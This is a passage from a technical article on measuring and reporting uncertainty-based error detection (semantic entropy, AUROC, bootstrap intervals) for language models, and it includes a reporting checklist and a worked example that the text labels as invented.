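To expose fragility, Chen and colleagues want researchers to report the area under the stability curve. A researcher measures AUROC at many values of one setting, such as temperature, and integrates over the range. Dividing by the width of the range from a to b turns the area into an average AUROC:

average = (1 / (b − a)) ∫ AUROC(T) dT

Of two invented methods, Method A measures disagreement between samples, so it fails when sampling becomes deterministic. Method B rewords the question and depends less on temperature.

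| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Method B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these averages:

| Range | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.785 | 0.745 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.753 | 0.738 |

Whether A or B does better depends on the temperature range. Chen and colleagues use 0 to 1 as their example, which favours B, but they also ask for the entire feasible range, and people can disagree about where that ends. A does better over the widest range, although at T = 0 it is no better than chance. A researcher could choose the range after seeing the results, which would reintroduce p-hacking in another form.

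The area also averages over settings that a given user may never run. An operator whose service fixes the temperature at 1 needs only the result at 1. Publishing the curve over a range chosen in advance, and stating its lowest point, gives readers all the information in the area and also shows any collapse.

### Detection with almost no false alarms

Chen and colleagues also object to AUROC because easy questions dominate it. They propose reporting the share of wrong answers that a system catches when it flags fewer than 0.1% of right answers. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, where identifying even a few people in the training data is a serious breach.

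This measure needs a very large test set. Among 1,000 right answers, a rate of 0.1% allows one false alarm, so a single odd question sets the threshold. With 10,000 right answers it allows ten, and the false-alarm rate still has a relative standard error of about 32%. Getting 10,000 right answers from a model that is right 70% of the time would take about 14,300 questions, or 143,000 sampled answers at ten per question. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold chosen in advance has a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 right answers without one false alarm. The sets of 400 questions that Farquhar and colleagues used are too small to set such a threshold or to check one.

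Discrete semantic entropy has a further difficulty, because it reaches its maximum when all ten answers differ. This can happen even when the answers are right, as with a request for any piece by Beethoven. If more than 0.1% of the right answers belong to such questions, every threshold that flags anything flags too many right answers, and the measured detection rate is zero.

Chen and colleagues want the detection rate to show whether an alarm catches confident errors. But a threshold high enough to spare 99.9% of right answers also misses many errors about which the model is moderately unsure, so a low detection rate doesn't show which kind of error was missed. The error rate among questions on which all the samples agreed measures confident errors more directly and requires far fewer questions. An operator who fears missed errors more than interruptions should also ask how many right answers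 the system flags when it catches, say, 95% of the wrong ones.

### What official guidance covers

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary, is written for technical staff, and covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST's news list included no final version in early December.

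Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) credits the draft with separating variation due to the random sampling of answers from variation due to the choice of test questions. It objects that the draft omits asking a system how confident it is and comparing the reply with the outcome. The researchers had run each task five times in a study of 14 models. They found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of calibration more than accuracy, because a system looks overconfident when the key marks its confident, correct answers as wrong.

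The most detailed advice on settings is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to:

- document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k;
- record the model version, the provider and the reasoning effort;
- run several trials per question and keep full logs;
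- report standard errors or intervals;
- choose settings on different questions from those used for the final result.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, likewise recommends reporting the model version, temperature and prompts, and giving intervals with almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for its accuracy.

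This advice is mainly about scores such as accuracy and only partly applies to entropy. Extra trials make an accuracy figure more precise without changing its average. For plug-in entropy, they also raise the average, because the small-sample bias shrinks. Two laboratories could follow all of the advice and still publish different average entropies just because one drew five answers and the other drew ten. Neither the network nor the Canadian post gives rules for estimating entropy or grouping answers by meaning, and the network leaves interpreting results out of scope.

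The suggested division of the questions also needs adapting. The International Network recommends, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. If a researcher kept 100 of 400 questions for the final test, and the model got half of those wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.85. When temperature is the only setting to tune, it makes more sense to keep most of the questions for the test.

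### The minimum report

Each item below prevents a particular mistake.

| Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, test dates and reasoning effort | The provider changes the model or a default, and readers credit the method |
| Full prompt | Another team words the question differently and samples from another distribution |
| Number of answers, n | An operator applies a threshold chosen with ten answers to scores from five |
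| Temperature, and evidence that the service applies it | The service ignores the setting, and unchanged results look like robustness |
| Truncation, and whether it comes before or after temperature | A hidden default deletes rare answers, and the model looks certain |
| Length limit, and the number of empty or cut-off answers | The program drops the longest runs, which may be the hardest cases |
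| Source of any token probabilities | A score combines answers from one temperature with probabilities from another |
| Estimator, written as a formula with its units | Two programs compute different quantities under one name |
| Grouping program, its rule and its agreement with a person | Split paraphrases pass for uncertainty |
| Class counts for every question | Readers can't apply another formula or correct the bias |
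| How the graded answer arose and who or what marked it | Marking errors pass for a strength or weakness of the score |
| Every setting tried, and the questions used to choose one | Luck passes for improvement |
| Answers and other model calls used by each method | A method wins because it had more computation |

The class counts take almost no space and allow more reanalysis than anything else in the report. From "7, 2, 1", a reader can compute the plug-in estimate or any of the corrected ones. A reader can also compare these ten answers with a study that drew only five, by averaging the plug-in entropy over every way of picking five of the ten. The result is 0.65 nats, which is an unbiased estimate of what five draws give on average. Ecologists use the same procedure, called rarefaction, to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. It can estimate the result for a smaller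 sample, but not for a larger one.

Equal sampling budgets matter most when a paper introduces a new method. Inv-Entropy draws fifty answers per question, so a fair comparison would give semantic entropy fifty answers too, or show both methods at several budgets. The budget should also include calls to the grouping model. Comparing answers with one another takes many calls, since ten answers form 45 pairs and forty form 780. McCabe and colleagues cut some of their datasets partly for this reason.

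### Intervals for questions and for answers

A result can vary with the questions the researcher chooses and with the answers the model samples for each question. The claim determines which of these sources of variation an interval should include. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to average entropy and AUROC.

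The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval by computer. To include both sources of variation, a program can work as follows:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and allowing repeats.
2. For each one, draw n answers from the n it has, again allowing repeats.
3. Recompute the scores and the overall result.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

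This looks thorough, but it counts the randomness of the answers twice. The score of each question already contains that randomness, and step 2 adds it again. Take 400 questions whose expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 nats, with random variation of 0.25 nats in each score from ten answers. For the average entropy, the standard errors are:

| What the program resamples | Standard error | Suitable claim |
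|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.013 | Average on these 400 questions |
| Questions only | 0.024 | Average on similar questions |
| Questions and answers | 0.027 | Neither, because it is too wide |

Resampling answers also repeats the small-sample bias. The sample split seven, two and one has an entropy of 0.80 nats, compared with the model's 1.16, and resamples of ten answers from it average only 0.69. If the original answers all agree, every resample agrees too, and the estimated variation is zero. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a simulation with repeated runs per input, warns of a related error in measuring accuracy, where some bootstrap strategies describe a different quantity from the one intended.

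Resampling whole questions, with each question's answers kept together, is better for claims that extend to similar questions. To measure the randomness of the answers separately, a researcher can draw a second, independent set of answers to perhaps a hundred questions. Half the average squared difference between each question's two scores estimates the variance due to sampling, and avoids both problems caused by reusing answers. Neither interval includes the remaining bias, so showing it requires a plot of the score against n, the number of answers per question.

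In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against the usual intervals based on the central limit theorem, which treat an average as normally distributed, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, whether that is the correct or the incorrect answers. If a model gets only 20 of 400 questions wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.06, more than twice what it would be if half the answers were wrong.

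Comparisons between methods should use the difference in their scores on the same questions. Suppose two methods have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79, each with a standard error of 0.024. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap of 0.04 is only 1.2 times its standard error. If both methods tend to do badly on the same questions, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gap is 2.6 times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. Checking whether the intervals overlap, as the Canadian post does to judge whether one model beats another, would miss this difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a Python library for such paired tests and for calculating how many questions a comparison needs.

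### A completed example

Everything in this report is invented, including the model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flag wrong answers to pharmacy questions |
| Model | Example-12B, weights of 3 March 2026, run on the developer's own server, 2–6 November 2026; no reasoning mode |
| Questions | 1,200 in all: 400 for tuning and 800 for the test; prompt and questions published |
| Graded answer | One per question at the deployed settings, T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95; a judge model marked it and agreed with a pharmacist on 188 of 200 |
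| Sampled answers | n = 10, T = 1.2, no truncation, limit of 200 tokens; 31 of 8,000 test answers hit the limit, and all stayed in the sample |
| Score | Discrete semantic entropy in nats, plug-in formula, no token probabilities |
| Grouping | Entailment in both directions; agreed with a person on 91% of 300 pairs |
| Class counts | Published for every question; question 17 is 7, 2, 1 |
| Tuning results | AUROC of 0.71, 0.75, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.76 at T = 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 |
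| Test result | 560 right and 240 wrong; AUROC 0.76 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.80) |
| Baseline | Log-probability of the graded answer at T = 1, no extra answers: AUROC 0.72; paired difference 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| Threshold | 1.0 nats, chosen on the tuning questions; flags 65% of wrong and 26% of right test answers |
| Unanimous samples | 300 questions, of which the model got 36 wrong (12%) |
| Average entropy against n | 0.58, 0.70, 0.77 and 0.81 nats with 5, 10, 20 and 40 answers, on 200 test questions |

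Most published reports would leave out the last two rows. The alarm misses 84 errors, and in 36 of them all ten samples agree, so lowering the threshold can't catch those without flagging every answer. The average entropy is still rising at forty answers, so 0.70 nats understates the model's uncertainty. The alarm may still be useful, because it was tested with ten answers per question, the same number the deployed system uses. If the operator wanted to save money by drawing five, the published counts would show the effect on the alarm before anyone changed the system.

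Reporting the tuning row addresses the concern about p-hacking by showing readers that AUROC varies by 0.07 over the range and that the lowest temperature performed worst. The test AUROC is slightly below the best tuning AUROC, as one would expect after choosing the highest of five.

### The cost of a full report

Sampling takes a lot of compute, and Cecere and colleagues object that the search for the best temperature must be repeated for every new combination of model and dataset. In the invented example, the main test took 8,000 sampled answers. Tuning took another 20,000 (five temperatures, 400 questions and ten answers each), and the plot against n took 6,000. The full report therefore needed 34,000 answers, more than four times as many as the main test alone.

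Most of that is avoidable. Fixing the temperature in advance, for example at T = 1, cuts the 20,000 tuning answers to 4,000, which the developer still needs to choose the threshold. Extending to forty samples per question on 50 questions instead of 200 cuts the 6,000 to 1,500. The total is then 13,500, or 69% more than the main test alone. Nearly all the other items describe choices already made or files already on disk, so they only need to be written down. The main exception is having people check the grouping and marking.

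When the total number of answers is limited, sampling more questions is usually better for comparing methods at one fixed n, and sampling more answers per question is usually better for describing how uncertain a model is. In the earlier example with 400 questions and ten answers each, the average entropy has a standard error of 0.024 nats. Dividing the same 4,000 answers among 800 questions, with five each, would reduce the standard error to about 0.019, but the average would be further below the true entropy.

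Calculating statistical power before the test can also prevent a wasted experiment. With 400 questions, half answered incorrectly, and the correlation of 0.8 used above, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC difference of about 0.043. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take nearly 1,900 questions. A team that can test only 400 should say so and draw no conclusion about smaller differences.
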